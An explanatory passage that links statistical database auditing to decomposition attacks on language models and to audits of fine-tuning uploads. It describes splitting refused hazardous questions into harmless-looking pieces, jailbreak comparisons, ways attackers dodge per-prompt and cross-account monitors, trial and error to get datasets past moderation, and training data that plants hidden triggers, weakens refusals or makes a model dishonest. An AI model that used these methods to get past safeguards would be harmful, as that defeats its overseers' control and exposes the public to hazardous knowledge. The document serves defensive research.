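2. If max(*a*, *b*) is less than 9, the answer would reveal that *c* = 9.

An auditor that refuses only revealing answers will answer in the first case and refuse in the second. A user who knows this rule and gets a refusal can conclude that *c* = 9, which is the fact the refusal was meant to hide.

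Shmatikov's slides include another example, from Kobbi Nissim, in which a refusal gives away every value. The auditor has answered that three numbers add up to 15, and it refuses to give the highest. Knowing the highest would fix a value only if it were 5, because all three numbers would then have to be 5. The user can therefore infer from the refusal that all three are 5.

With yes-or-no data, the damage can spread through the whole database. Suppose Jun asks how many people in a pair are union members. An auditor that withholds only revealing counts will answer if the count is 1, because either person could be the member, and refuse if it is 0 or 2. Jun therefore learns from either response whether the two people have the same status. Nine pairs can link all ten employees in a chain, and Jun knows his own status, so he can work out everybody else's.

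Many auditing schemes had this flaw. Kenthapadi writes in his doctoral thesis, *Models and Algorithms for Data Privacy*, that earlier work had overlooked it, and that an attacker could use some of the proposed auditors to expose a large fraction of the people in a database. An offline test can correctly identify which sets of answers are revealing and still be unsafe in an online auditor, because the user also sees the refusals. In *Simulatable Auditing in Micro-Databases*, Deng found the same difficulty where an organisation releases whole tables with some of the detail removed. There, too, answering the next request and denying it may both be unsafe.

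### Refusing without looking at the answer

Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Nina Mishra and Nissim proposed simulatable auditing as a remedy in 2005. An auditor is simulatable if it decides whether to refuse using only what the user already knows: the past queries, their answers, and the new query. The user could run the same procedure and get the same decision, so a refusal reveals nothing about the data.

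One way to build such an auditor is to consider every dataset that fits the past answers, and not just the real one:

Refuse a query if, for at least one dataset that fits the past answers, the true answer would reveal a protected value.

After the answer max(*a*, *b*, *c*) = 9, one possible dataset is *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 9, for which max(*a*, *b*) would be 2 and would reveal that *c* is 9. The auditor therefore refuses max(*a*, *b*) whatever the real values are, so the user can't learn from the refusal which value is 9.

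The drawback is that the auditor also refuses when the answer would have been harmless. If the highest value is equally likely to be *a*, *b* or *c*, two out of three of these refusals withhold an answer that would not in itself have exposed anybody. The auditor can't make exceptions for those answers, because a refusal would then once again identify *c* as the highest value. It can still answer some other queries. For two new people with values *d* and *e*, the auditor can safely give max(*a*, *d*, *e*), because no possible answer would single anybody out.

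Other queries force the auditor to refuse much more often. In Nissim's example of three numbers that add up to 15, a simulatable auditor of this kind must always refuse to give the highest, because all three might be 5 and the answer would then reveal them. It must refuse even if the numbers are salaries recorded to the cent, which are very unlikely to be equal. With yes-or-no data such as union membership, the auditor has to refuse every count, including the first, because the people counted might all be members and the count would then reveal their statuses. This makes the database useless.

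Kenthapadi's thesis therefore adds a second definition of privacy, based on probability. The auditor starts with an assumption about how likely different values are. An answer counts as a breach if it greatly changes the probability that a person's value lies in some small interval. Suppose a user begins with a 10 percent chance that a salary is between 30,000 and 33,000 euros. An answer that raised this to 11 percent might be acceptable, but one that raised it to 90 percent would not be. The near-disclosure of Farah's and Goran's pay counts as a breach under this definition, though not under the exact one. The auditor can also ignore datasets that are possible but extremely unlikely, so it doesn't have to refuse a query because of one of them.

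The protection then depends on the auditor's starting assumption. If the auditor assumes that salaries are spread evenly over a wide range, but the user knows that nearly everybody in wardrobe earns about 17,000, the auditor will miscalculate what the user has learned.

Instead of making refusals uninformative, an auditor can work out what each one reveals and account for it in later decisions. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* describes such an auditor, which handles mixtures of sums, maximums, minimums and other statistics.

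### Users who pool their answers

An auditor that keeps a separate log for each user has the same weakness as overlap control, since Jun can ask for one total and have a friend ask for the other. The auditor can prevent this by checking a single log of everybody's queries. Any row that some users can build together can also be built from the full log, so if the full log is safe, every smaller combination of logs is too, and the auditor doesn't need to check each possible group of conspirators. The computation is no harder in principle, but the auditor has to treat all users as if they were working together. At the theatre, everyone would share at most nine independent totals for as long as the data stay the same, and one careless or malicious user could use them all up.

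Adam and Wortmann doubted that auditing would work in real systems, partly because they thought it infeasible to account for collusion among several users. They still considered it too early to rule the method out. The operator cannot be sure from a log whether two users are sharing answers, so it must either trust them not to or give both less information.

### What users know from elsewhere

If a user already knows a particular value, the auditor can record this as another row in the log. For Jun, it would add Jun's unit vector and then refuse any query that would let him work out someone else's salary from his own. This works only if the auditor knows who is asking and what they already know.

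To protect the theatre's staff from any one colleague, the auditor needs a stricter rule that refuses a query if it would put a row with only one or two non-zero entries in the row space, since a person who knows one of two values could work out the other. The total for Amir and Bea breaks this rule immediately. To guard against *p* colleagues who share what they know, the auditor has to exclude every row with *p* + 1 or fewer non-zero entries. As with the limit on overlap, the operator has to guess *p*. Adam and Wortmann rated the basic method very low for robustness because it gives out statistics on groups so small that a little outside knowledge can reveal a lot about their members.

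The auditor can also overestimate what users know. The row-space test assumes that the user knows exactly who is in each group. Adam and Wortmann, following Denning, note that most users would rarely know this, so the method may protect people better in practice than the test indicates. It will also refuse some queries that a user without this knowledge could not have exploited.

### Data that change

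The row-space method assumes that the data stay the same. If the theatre hires a new lighting technician, a user who asks for the lighting total before and after the hire can subtract one answer from the other to get the technician's salary. Shieh and Lin (1999) therefore argue in *Auditing user queries in dynamic statistical databases* that the auditor has to protect old values, new values and the changes between them.

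Shieh and Lin show that deleting people's columns from the log when they leave causes two kinds of error. Suppose the auditor has answered a query about Amir and Bea, and Bea then leaves. Deleting her column turns (1, 1) into a row with a single 1, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the user knows Amir's salary. The opposite error is worse. Suppose a user has the lighting total, 125, and Dina leaves. Deleting her column makes the old query look identical to a query about the three lighting staff who remain. The auditor treats a request for their total as a repetition and answers 103, and the user can subtract to learn that Dina earned 22.

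The auditor therefore has to keep the columns of people who have left and add columns for newcomers and changed values. A small database with high turnover can end up with an enormous log, so Chin restricted the original method to databases that never change.

Shieh and Lin found a case in which deletion is safe. They link two people if some row in the log includes both, and people connected by a chain of links form a cluster. If everybody in a cluster has left, no future query can involve any of them, so the auditor can delete the whole cluster. But one remaining employee keeps the entire cluster in the log, and a single query about the total payroll links everybody who worked at the theatre at the time. Shieh and Lin also save space by giving one column to each group of people whom users have always queried together.

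## What happens when a harmful question is split into harmless ones put to a language model?

In a decomposition attack, someone who wants an answer that a language model would refuse to give asks it a series of permitted questions, then works out the forbidden answer from the replies. Attackers can use a second model, which runs on their own computer and has no safety training, to combine the replies. This second model will attempt any question but usually has less knowledge than the best commercial models, so the attacker uses a commercial model to fill the gaps.

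Researchers needed another way to measure how much a set of prose replies reveals, because prose can't be written as equations the way salary totals can.

### Forbidden outputs and forbidden knowledge

Suppose the theatre has chosen its next head of lighting from the department's four members and has told its staff chatbot not to reveal the name. Jun could try to trick the chatbot into naming the person, or he could ask whether the theatre has ordered a new parking permit this month and whether anyone in lighting is going full-time. The chatbot answers yes to the first and no to the second. Jun knows that heads of department work full-time and get a permit. Amir and Carlos already have permits, and Dina works part-time, so the new head is probably Bea.

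*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the two approaches by what the attacker wants. A security adversary wants a forbidden output. Anyone with a list of forbidden outputs can check whether the attack worked, and a system is secure if no prompt produces one. Most jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety measures) are attacks of this kind. An inferential adversary wants forbidden knowledge and doesn't care whether the model states it. Success is a matter of degree and depends on what the attacker believed before and after asking.

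The theatre's chatbot could be perfectly secure in the first sense and still expose Bea. An output filter wouldn't help, because neither reply mentions her. Some jailbreaks also spread a request over several messages, but they are meant to make the model produce forbidden text, which an output filter might catch.

### Measuring leakage

Glukhov and colleagues measure leakage by comparing the attacker's belief in the correct answer before and after the questions:

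leakage = *p*(after) × log[*p*(after) / *p*(before)]

Jun began with four equally likely candidates, so his *p*(before) for Bea was 0.25. He can't be certain afterwards, because the permit might be for somebody in another department. If his belief in Bea has risen to 0.90, the leakage is

0.90 × ln(0.90 / 0.25) = 0.90 × 1.281 ≈ 1.15 nats.

A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits. If Jun had become certain, the leakage would have been ln 4, or 1.39 nats, the most anyone can learn from that starting point.

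Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief takes into account how sure the attacker ends up. The logarithm alone, though a more familiar measure, depends only on the ratio between the two beliefs. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both would score 2.20, even though the first attacker is now fairly sure of the answer and the second still thinks it very unlikely. With the multiplication, the first scores 1.98 and the second 0.02.

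The museum's four-digit vault code shows what the weighting does to pieces of a secret:

| Digits the attacker has learned | Belief in the correct code | Leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| Three | 1 in 10 | 0.69 |
| Four | Certain | 9.21 |

A check applied to each answer separately, with a limit of 0.01 nats per answer, would release all four digits one after another. A useful limit therefore has to cover the whole series of answers. Glukhov and colleagues call this kind of guarantee information censorship.

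A provider has to guess *p*(before), just as the database operator had to guess how many salaries a user already knew. In an experiment, researchers can avoid guessing by using a language model as the attacker and reading *p*(before) from the probabilities it assigns to each option in a multiple-choice question.

### The 2024 experiment

Glukhov and colleagues took their questions from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions meant as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge. They kept the 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that Meta's safety filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged as unsafe. The same filter then checked the prompts and replies between the attacking model and its target, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. An attack typically involved six exchanges. For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, an established jailbreak method in which one model repeatedly rewrites a prompt until another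 model complies.

| Attacking model and subject | Leakage, split questions | Leakage, jailbreak | Flags per attack, split questions | Flags per attack, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, biology | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| Mistral 7B, chemistry | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 2.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, biology | 0.59 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chemistry | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.58 |

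With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the biology questions extracted about twice as much information as the jailbreak did, a statistically significant difference, though not a highly significant one (*p* = 0.034). In chemistry, the gap for the same attacker could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.317). Llama 3.1 8B extracted less than Mistral 7B, but with Llama the advantage of splitting was significant in both subjects.

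The filters also flagged the split questions less often, which matters if a provider suspends accounts after repeated flags. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak did worse because disguising a question from the filter conflicts with getting a clear answer to it. An attacker who splits the question can learn something from every exchange.

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale for the conference version of *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, with 744 questions, three attacking models and four targets. One target had undergone "unlearning", a form of training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. Splitting still leaked more on average than the jailbreak. But it often failed when a smaller question had lost the context needed to answer it, or when the original asked for a single fact and couldn't be usefully split.

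The choice of questions weakens both versions. The conference paper notes that experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9 percent of questions from the set without refusing. They also found that when a model will answer a question, splitting it gives worse results than asking it directly. The 2024 experiment therefore shows that the method can get information past a filter, but provides little evidence about access to dangerous knowledge.

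### Harder questions

Brown and colleagues built a stricter test from questions that a small model without safeguards usually gets wrong, that a strong model with safety training refuses, and that strong models answer consistently when they don't refuse. About one percent of the candidate questions met all three conditions, leaving fifty on biology and a few on computer security. The researchers treated an answer as correct if three strong models agreed on it, and no expert checked the answers.

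GPT-5 answered 1.3 percent of the biology questions correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 18.7 percent, and splitting the questions raised it to 45.3 percent, or 50.6 percent with an improved version of the method. On its own, the small model that combined the answers could do little better than guess. Splitting had no such advantage over jailbreaks against models that refused less. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, the best jailbreak reached 88.7 percent and the improved splitting method reached 82.0 percent.

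The attacker's own model matters just as much. Qwen3 235B, a large model that anyone can download, scored 73 percent on the biology questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, so an attacker using it would have gained nothing from GPT-5. The benefit of stopping decomposition attacks therefore depends on how far the provider's model is ahead of free ones in the subject. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap will have changed.

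### Keeping a history for each user

Filters that judge one prompt at a time did poorly on the split questions. Brown and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector would score 1. The harmless prompts in their test were also pieces of biology questions, but the models were willing to answer those questions. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.60 on split questions and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training the filter on examples of the attacks raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

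An obvious next step is to show the detector a user's most recent prompts together. This worked when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but failed when harmless ones pushed them out of the window. Brown and colleagues therefore kept each user's most suspicious prompts rather than the most recent. Their system works as follows:

1. A filter scores every prompt the user sends.
2. A buffer stores the prompts with the highest scores, up to thirty, however long ago the user sent them.
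3. When a new prompt arrives, a language model reads the whole buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. If so, the service refuses further requests.

The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with histories of 10 to 400 prompts. With the trained version of Llama Guard as the judge, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama 3 70B, a larger model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86, perhaps because that model was better at detecting how the prompts were related. Large amounts of harmless filler still increased false alarms considerably.

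The buffer keeps only what already looks suspicious, unlike a database auditor's log, so it can lose a piece that looks completely innocent. It also works only if all of an attacker's prompts come from one account. Brown and colleagues argue that switching accounts takes attackers time and money, and that providers could make it slower and more expensive by verifying identities or payments more strictly.

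### Comparing requests from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about thirty targets. The attackers split the operation into small tasks that looked like routine security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

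Their 2026 monitor automates that kind of search. It gives each request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from any account. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together. In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30 percent earlier than a standard monitor, with almost no added delay for about 99 percent of requests. Its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic. They tested up to a hundred harmless conversations for every harmful one, and attacks are probably much rarer in a real service.

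*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, April 2026) assumes that the provider has no reliable information about who sent a request, so the system has to link the pieces of an attack by content alone. This is difficult because the pieces of a single plan may have little vocabulary or subject matter in common.

TwinGate uses two encoders, which are models that turn a text into a list of numbers so that a computer can measure how similar two texts are. The first compares the literal meaning of requests. The second has learned from thousands of attacks to place pieces of the same harmful plan close together, even when they look unrelated, and to keep harmless requests away from them. For each new request, the system takes two steps:

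1. If the request means nearly the same as an earlier one, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. This prevents popular harmless questions from looking like a coordinated attack.
2. Otherwise, TwinGate compares the request's position in the second encoder with those of all stored requests. If any of them is close enough, it blocks the new request.

The first piece of an attack normally gets through, because the system has nothing to compare it with. In one test, the first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker had already received one or two answers. Waiting for two close matches instead of one reduced the share of attacks caught from 77 to 73 percent, and waiting for three reduced it to 51 percent.

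TwinGate blocked at least one piece of more than 76 percent of harmful plans absent from its training data, and wrongly blocked fewer than 0.2 percent of harmless requests. It cut an automated attacker's success rate from 99 percent against an undefended model to 9 percent. Attackers who adapted to the defence, including one with full access to its encoders, succeeded at most 18 percent of the time.

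Even a 0.2 percent error rate produces 2,000 wrongful refusals per million harmless requests. If the errors were independent, a customer who sent a hundred harmless requests would have about an 18 percent chance of at least one refusal.

Memory also limits detection. One 40-gigabyte graphics processor could hold about six million past requests, which a service receiving a thousand requests a second would accumulate in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues save space by merging similar old requests. Detection held up well when the memory could hold a quarter of the traffic, but it was clearly worse at 15 percent. More hardware could store more requests, but no service can keep them all indefinitely, so a patient attacker may be able to wait until earlier requests are no longer stored.

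### When the provider cannot tell who is sharing answers

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, August 2026) describes a limit that applies to every defence of this kind. Two of its five authors also worked on TwinGate. The paper considers an attacker who uses several identities that the service can't connect and combines the answers elsewhere.

Suppose three new accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful task. The accounts might all belong to one attacker, or to three strangers with ordinary purposes. The service receives the same requests either way, so any rule it applies will make the same decisions. A rule that allows all three requests lets the attacker succeed, while a rule that blocks one turns away an honest customer when the accounts belong to strangers. Understanding the requests better can't solve this, because the two cases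 differ in what happens to the answers afterwards.

The argument has the same form as the proof about per-example filters, but this time the service may consider its entire history of requests. It rests on these assumptions:

- No single piece completes the harmful task, and honest users also ask for each piece.
- The attacker can obtain identities that the service cannot link to one another.
- The service decides using only the requests, its account data and anything it can compute from them.

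Sun and colleagues also calculate the best possible trade-off under a further assumption, which is that nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's request for a piece from an honest user's. Suppose a task has three pieces, which honest users request 40, 25 and 10 times for each attack. The cheapest defence is to block the third piece. If the attacker makes only one attempt, the lowest achievable success rate is

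1 − *B* / 10,

where *B* is the average number of honest requests blocked. To halve the attacker's success, the service must turn away five honest requests on average, and to stop the attack completely it must turn away all ten.

The service can do much better by being stricter with newcomers if honest users have long-standing accounts and attackers have to use new ones. In the researchers' data, this could stop every single-attempt attack while refusing about 0.8 percent of the honest requests for the same pieces, compared with 17.5 percent if the honest users were also newcomers.

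Repeated attempts remove this advantage. An attacker with a one-in-five chance of getting a piece on each try has about a 97 percent chance of getting it within sixteen independent tries. Even when honest users were recognisable, the calculated success rate rose to 37 percent with two attempts and 92 percent with sixteen. Refusals also help the attacker, as they did in some database auditing schemes. Each refusal shows the attacker what doesn't work, while the service can't tell whether it has stopped an attack or turned away an honest customer.

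Sun and colleagues tested eight working defences on 91 programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of code. They allowed each defence to refuse at most 1 percent of these harmless requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. On the main test, the best defence that stayed within both limits still let 97.6 percent of single-attempt attacks succeed. TwinGate stayed within the limits by blocking nothing. Settings that met only the first limit blocked 43 to 63 percent of unrelated traffic.

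This doesn't contradict TwinGate's earlier results, because the two tests used different traffic. The harmless requests in the April test were not chosen to match the pieces of the attacks. The August test also used only programming tasks, which may have disadvantaged a system trained on other material.

Two idealised defences show that the difficulty lies in identifying who is combining the answers. The first had exact information about which piece of code each request would supply, and it kept a single log for all users, like a database auditor that treats all users as sharing answers. It had to refuse about 22 percent of the matching harmless requests to stop every attack. The second also had information about who was combining the answers, and it stopped every attack without refusing anyone else.

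A provider can escape the limit by getting some of that missing information or by making new identities harder to create. Sun and colleagues mention reliable identity checks, payment, caps on the number of requests, and controls on what users can do with the answers. These measures make a service less private or harder to use, and determined attackers may still get round them.

Whether searching for related requests is worthwhile depends on how common these attacks are, which researchers outside the companies can't easily find out. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) presents another system for finding such requests, but its experiments don't show how often the attacks happen in practice, because its authors had no access to providers' logs. The system would also have to store and search sensitive conversations from many sessions, so the authors recommend it only for monitoring and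 for choosing cases to review.

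## How far does the database problem match a fine-tuning upload?

The theatre's curious colleague and the person who splits up a forbidden question both combine information they got from a system. A fine-tuning customer instead supplies examples to the system, and training combines them, so only some of the database methods apply.

Early efforts to protect privacy removed names and other identifiers from datasets. They failed because an unusual combination of the remaining attributes could still identify somebody, especially with help from outside sources. Glukhov and colleagues argue that filtering a language model's answers one at a time fails for the same reason, but their argument is about what a model tells its users, not what customers train it on. The table extends the comparison to uploads, and the entries marked "new" are original analysis rather than published findings.

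| Statistical database | Fine-tuning service | Basis for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Protected value, such as Dina's salary | Forbidden behaviour, such as giving away the vault code | Glukhov and colleagues for forbidden knowledge; new for behaviour in general |
| Query, with its answer | Training example | New |
| History of answers | Upload | New |
| What the user knows from elsewhere | What the base model already knows | Glukhov and colleagues for an attacker's background knowledge; new for the base model |
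| Refused query | Rejected training job | New |

What the base model has already learned corresponds to the outside knowledge in the database problem. An upload with three digits of the vault code leaves ten possibilities, unless the base model learned the fourth digit from an old newspaper article. An auditor who reads only the upload would miss this, just as the theatre's auditor would miss what Jun learned from his payslip. The provider can at least query the base model, though nobody can list everything a large model has learned.

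### Where the comparison breaks

Unlike someone who queries a database, a fine-tuning customer supplies the information. The theatre's auditor keeps Dina's salary from people who don't know it, but a customer who uploads the vault code already knows it, so rejecting the job doesn't keep it from them. The provider can only prevent the model from passing the code on to others.

Ashby and colleagues list confidentiality, integrity and availability as three aims of information security, and they place inference and aggregation entirely under confidentiality. Many harmful uploads are closer to a failure of integrity, because they change how a system behaves, for example by teaching a model to give dishonest advice, but don't reveal any secrets.

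Fine-tuning customers also have more freedom than database users. The theatre's ten salaries are fixed, and a user can only choose among the 1,023 possible groups of employees. A customer writes both the prompts and the answers, so an auditor can't list the possible examples in advance.

Database answers and training examples differ most in how they combine. Database answers combine by known algebra, and an extra answer never reduces what a user can work out, so if a full log is safe, every part of it is safe too. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed with lists of numbers that training has neither property.

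The researchers told a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. With both sets in the training data, the copy answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael and never for the other prompts. Training on the added lists alone did not have this effect.

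Adding ordinary data can strengthen the effect, but it weakens the effect once lists from the German-speaking version become extremely rare. In a training set of 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers was zero when either none or all of the lists came from that version, and it peaked at about 59 percent when 30 percent of them did. An auditor therefore can't clear an upload by checking each part separately, and finding a part that would be harmful alone doesn't prove that the whole upload is harmful.

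Clarke and colleagues offer a simple explanation in which some of the database algebra reappears. Describe each list by two features, the number task and the name Michael. The special lists have both features, (1, 1), so a learner can't tell which of them goes with German. The ordinary lists have only the task, (1, 0). Subtracting one row from the other gives

(1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1),

which isolates the name, much as subtracting two salary totals isolated Dina.

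This is a toy model, and Clarke and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis. It doesn't explain why another small model, Gemma, learned the habit from about 50,000 special lists with no ordinary ones. It also doesn't cover the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. With a simpler optimizer, Gemma never answered in German, so the training method matters too. Customers control part of that method. They can set the batch size, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

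The experiments used small models and purpose-made data, so they don't show how often real uploads behave this way. They do show that an audit can't safely assume that adding examples only increases harm.

The last difference is that a database secret is a definite value. A user who concludes that Dina earns 22,000 euros is either right or wrong. Ashby and colleagues describe three standards for deciding whether permitted facts give away a protected one:

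- The facts prove it.
- The facts would prove it if certain assumptions were true.
- The facts make it more likely than some acceptable limit.

The row-space test meets the strictest of these standards, but an upload audit can usually meet only the loosest, so someone has to choose the limit.

Somebody also has to decide what counts as harm. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) wrote a detailed description of each behaviour they studied and had a language model score every answer 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1 for how clearly it showed that behaviour. Another description or another judge could have given different scores. Clarke and colleagues found their automated judge too lenient in one of their experiments. Two auditors can therefore disagree about the same model even if neither has miscalculated.

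### Two advantages of auditing an upload

Like an offline database auditor, a fine-tuning provider can examine the complete list, and it can do so before training starts. It can read the examples in any order, compare any of them, and reject the job before it causes harm. It can also ask the customer which examples to keep, which avoids the problem of an unimportant early query blocking a useful later one.

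The provider can also test the result by questioning the trained model before the customer gets it and comparing its answers with those of the original. The theatre, by contrast, can't look inside Jun's head to see whether he has worked out Dina's salary. Egler and colleagues gave their auditing agent what it needed for this kind of test: the dataset, the original model and the tuned one.

This suggests a new use for the leakage measure, with the model's belief in place of the attacker's. Suppose the base model gives the correct vault code a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the tuned model gives it 1 in 2. The leakage is

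0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.0001) ≈ 4.26 nats.

The provider can measure both probabilities instead of guessing what an outsider believes, but it has to know which questions to ask and how to word them.

The provider also has to test every version it releases. Microsoft saves a working copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the data, and customers can deploy any of the last three. When Clarke and colleagues retrained all of Gemma's weights, the German answers usually appeared and then disappeared in later passes, so testing only the final version would have missed them. Microsoft runs safety evaluations on the checkpoint it creates when a customer pauses a job, and it makes sense to evaluate the other checkpoints too.

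### Three kinds of combination

A customer can cause harm by spreading forbidden content across several examples. The vault code is the clearest example and the closest to a database attack. The auditor counts how many codes are still possible given the whole upload, then asks the trained model for the secret. Both checks work only if the provider has already identified the secret.

A pattern that appears only across examples needs another approach. Suppose the theatre trains a model to sort job applications and uploads 200 past decisions. The theatre gave a sensible reason for each rejection, such as a weak reference or a missing qualification. But it rejected every applicant over fifty, including some whose references were at least as good as those of younger people it hired. No example contains a piece of a secret, and combining all 200 wouldn't produce a forbidden text.

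The auditor has to think of age first, then compare the decisions across age groups and give the trained model pairs of applications that differ only in age. Twenty yes-or-no features make 190 pairs to compare, and some will look related by chance, so a wide search raises the false positive rate. Some patterns are easier to find. In one of Egler and colleagues' tests, the auditing agent worked out a private code from three examples and then used it to question the tuned model.

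Training may have a side effect even when the upload contains no hidden fact or suspicious pattern. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used to train Claude Opus 4.7. Only after the model's release was the data found to have made it more dishonest. Nothing about ordinary business training suggests that result, and Anthropic was not attacking its own model.

Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 datasets like this, covering eight behaviours. Machine-learning researchers who read a sample of 64 predicted an induced behaviour correctly in 63 percent of trials, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A leading language model reached 86 percent. An auditor of a real upload would have a harder task, because nobody supplies a short list of possible behaviours. Reading the data can suggest what to test, but auditors also need to test the trained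 model on subjects unrelated to the upload.

The right response differs too. Someone who scatters a vault code through an upload probably does it deliberately, while a customer whose business examples make a model dishonest probably didn't intend that and needs to be told what went wrong. But an auditor can't sort uploads this way before examining them, and one upload can belong to more than one group. Michael's number lists, for example, contain a pattern (the name) and also produce a side effect (the German). A provider concerned about all three groups therefore has to run all three kinds of check.

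### When one upload follows another

A customer can use a previously tuned model as the base for a new fine-tuning job. OpenAI allows this, and Microsoft offers it for OpenAI's models under the name "continuous fine-tuning".

A limit of two vault-code digits per upload protects very little, because a customer can train a model on the first two digits and then train the resulting model on the last two. Each upload passes an audit of its whole dataset, but the final model may hold all four digits. The audit therefore needs to cover every upload used to train the model, starting from the provider's own version.

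Tests also need to account for earlier fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues assumed that the model was harmless before fine-tuning and looked only for what the new training had added. That is reasonable when the starting model is the provider's own, but not when it is one the customer has already fine-tuned. If a provider allowed each job to raise the rate of harmful answers by one percentage point over the previous version, ten jobs could raise it by ten points. A fixed limit, which Microsoft uses, avoids this, as does comparing each version with the original model.

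*Attack via Overfitting* (2025) reports that two rounds of training on harmless-looking data weakened models' refusals. Five practitioners who inspected one version of the data found nothing suspicious.

Pooling all the old uploads and auditing them as one dataset would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because the order of training also affects the result. Later examples can make a model forget earlier ones, whereas a database user who has learned Dina's salary still knows it after later queries. Later training can also hide a problem. Clarke and colleagues describe earlier research in which further training on harmless data made misaligned models behave well on ordinary prompts, but the misbehaviour returned when a prompt resembled the original training data. An auditor who hasn't seen the first upload won't know which prompts to try.

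The training records may be gone by the time an auditor needs them. Microsoft lets customers delete their training files and copy checkpoints between subscriptions, and it keeps only the final verdict from its safety evaluation. A later auditor could therefore have a tuned model but no record of how it was trained. A provider could attach a history to the model and include it with every copy. Keeping the full uploads would give the most information, while a summary of subjects, unusual prompts and past test results would expose less of the customer's data.

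The provider has an advantage over the theatre, where Jun and a friend can combine their answers at home. Training examples can combine only inside one model, which the provider usually hosts, so a log attached to the model would record them even if they came from several accounts. The log doesn't help if a customer trains separate models on separate pieces and combines the models' answers elsewhere. The provider then faces the earlier problem of identities it can't link.

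### What a customer learns from a rejection

A refused database query may reveal something about the data. A fine-tuning customer already knows what is in the upload, so a rejected job instead reveals something about the provider's rule and, if the job was rejected after training, about what the trained model does.

How much a rejection reveals depends on its message. OpenAI's rejection notice, which a customer quotes in the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, gives two possible reasons: the file has "too many examples" that break the usage policies, or it is meant to produce outputs that do. The notice names no example or category. The words "too many" suggest that OpenAI counts violations across the file, though it could still judge each example separately before counting.

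Microsoft's data check reveals more than a bare pass or fail, which carries at most one bit of information. It can name any combination of four harm categories, so there are sixteen possible results, including a pass, and one result can carry up to four bits. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, quotes a message that also gave a number, "violence (70)", and had a blank space for the line numbers of sample violations.

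Detail of this kind helps honest customers. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and needed the flagged examples, so it wanted to know whether Microsoft could adjust the check. The same detail would help an attacker find what the check misses. Vague messages slow both down but don't stop either from trying again. In *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, one customer describes trial and error as the only effective way to get a dataset accepted.

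A simulatable rule would let customers work out the verdict for themselves, so they would learn nothing new from a rejection. Suppose the provider keeps the museum's real vault code, 7391, on file and rejects any upload that has at least three of its digits in the right places. A burglar whose upload was rejected would learn that most of a guess was right. A simulatable version would reject any upload that states three or more digits of the museum's code, whether they are right or wrong. The burglar could predict that rejection, so would learn nothing about the code from it. However, the provider would also reject a harmless puzzle with an invented code, just as a simulatable database auditor withholds some harmless answers.

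In general, such a rule could depend only on the upload, the published procedure and facts about the base model that the customer can already observe. OpenAI's checks don't appear to meet this standard. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer reports that OpenAI rejected a file even though its public moderation tool had flagged none of the examples. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another customer reports that a dataset that had once produced an acceptable model failed when trained again with the same settings. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from recurring. These are individual complaints about datasets that outsiders can't inspect, but they suggest the verdict can depend on the state of the provider's system as well as on the upload.

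Tests of the trained model are even harder to make simulatable. The customer would have to run the same training and tests, which is impossible if the provider keeps the weights private. A provider that wanted a fully simulatable rule would have to give up one of its two advantages over a database auditor.

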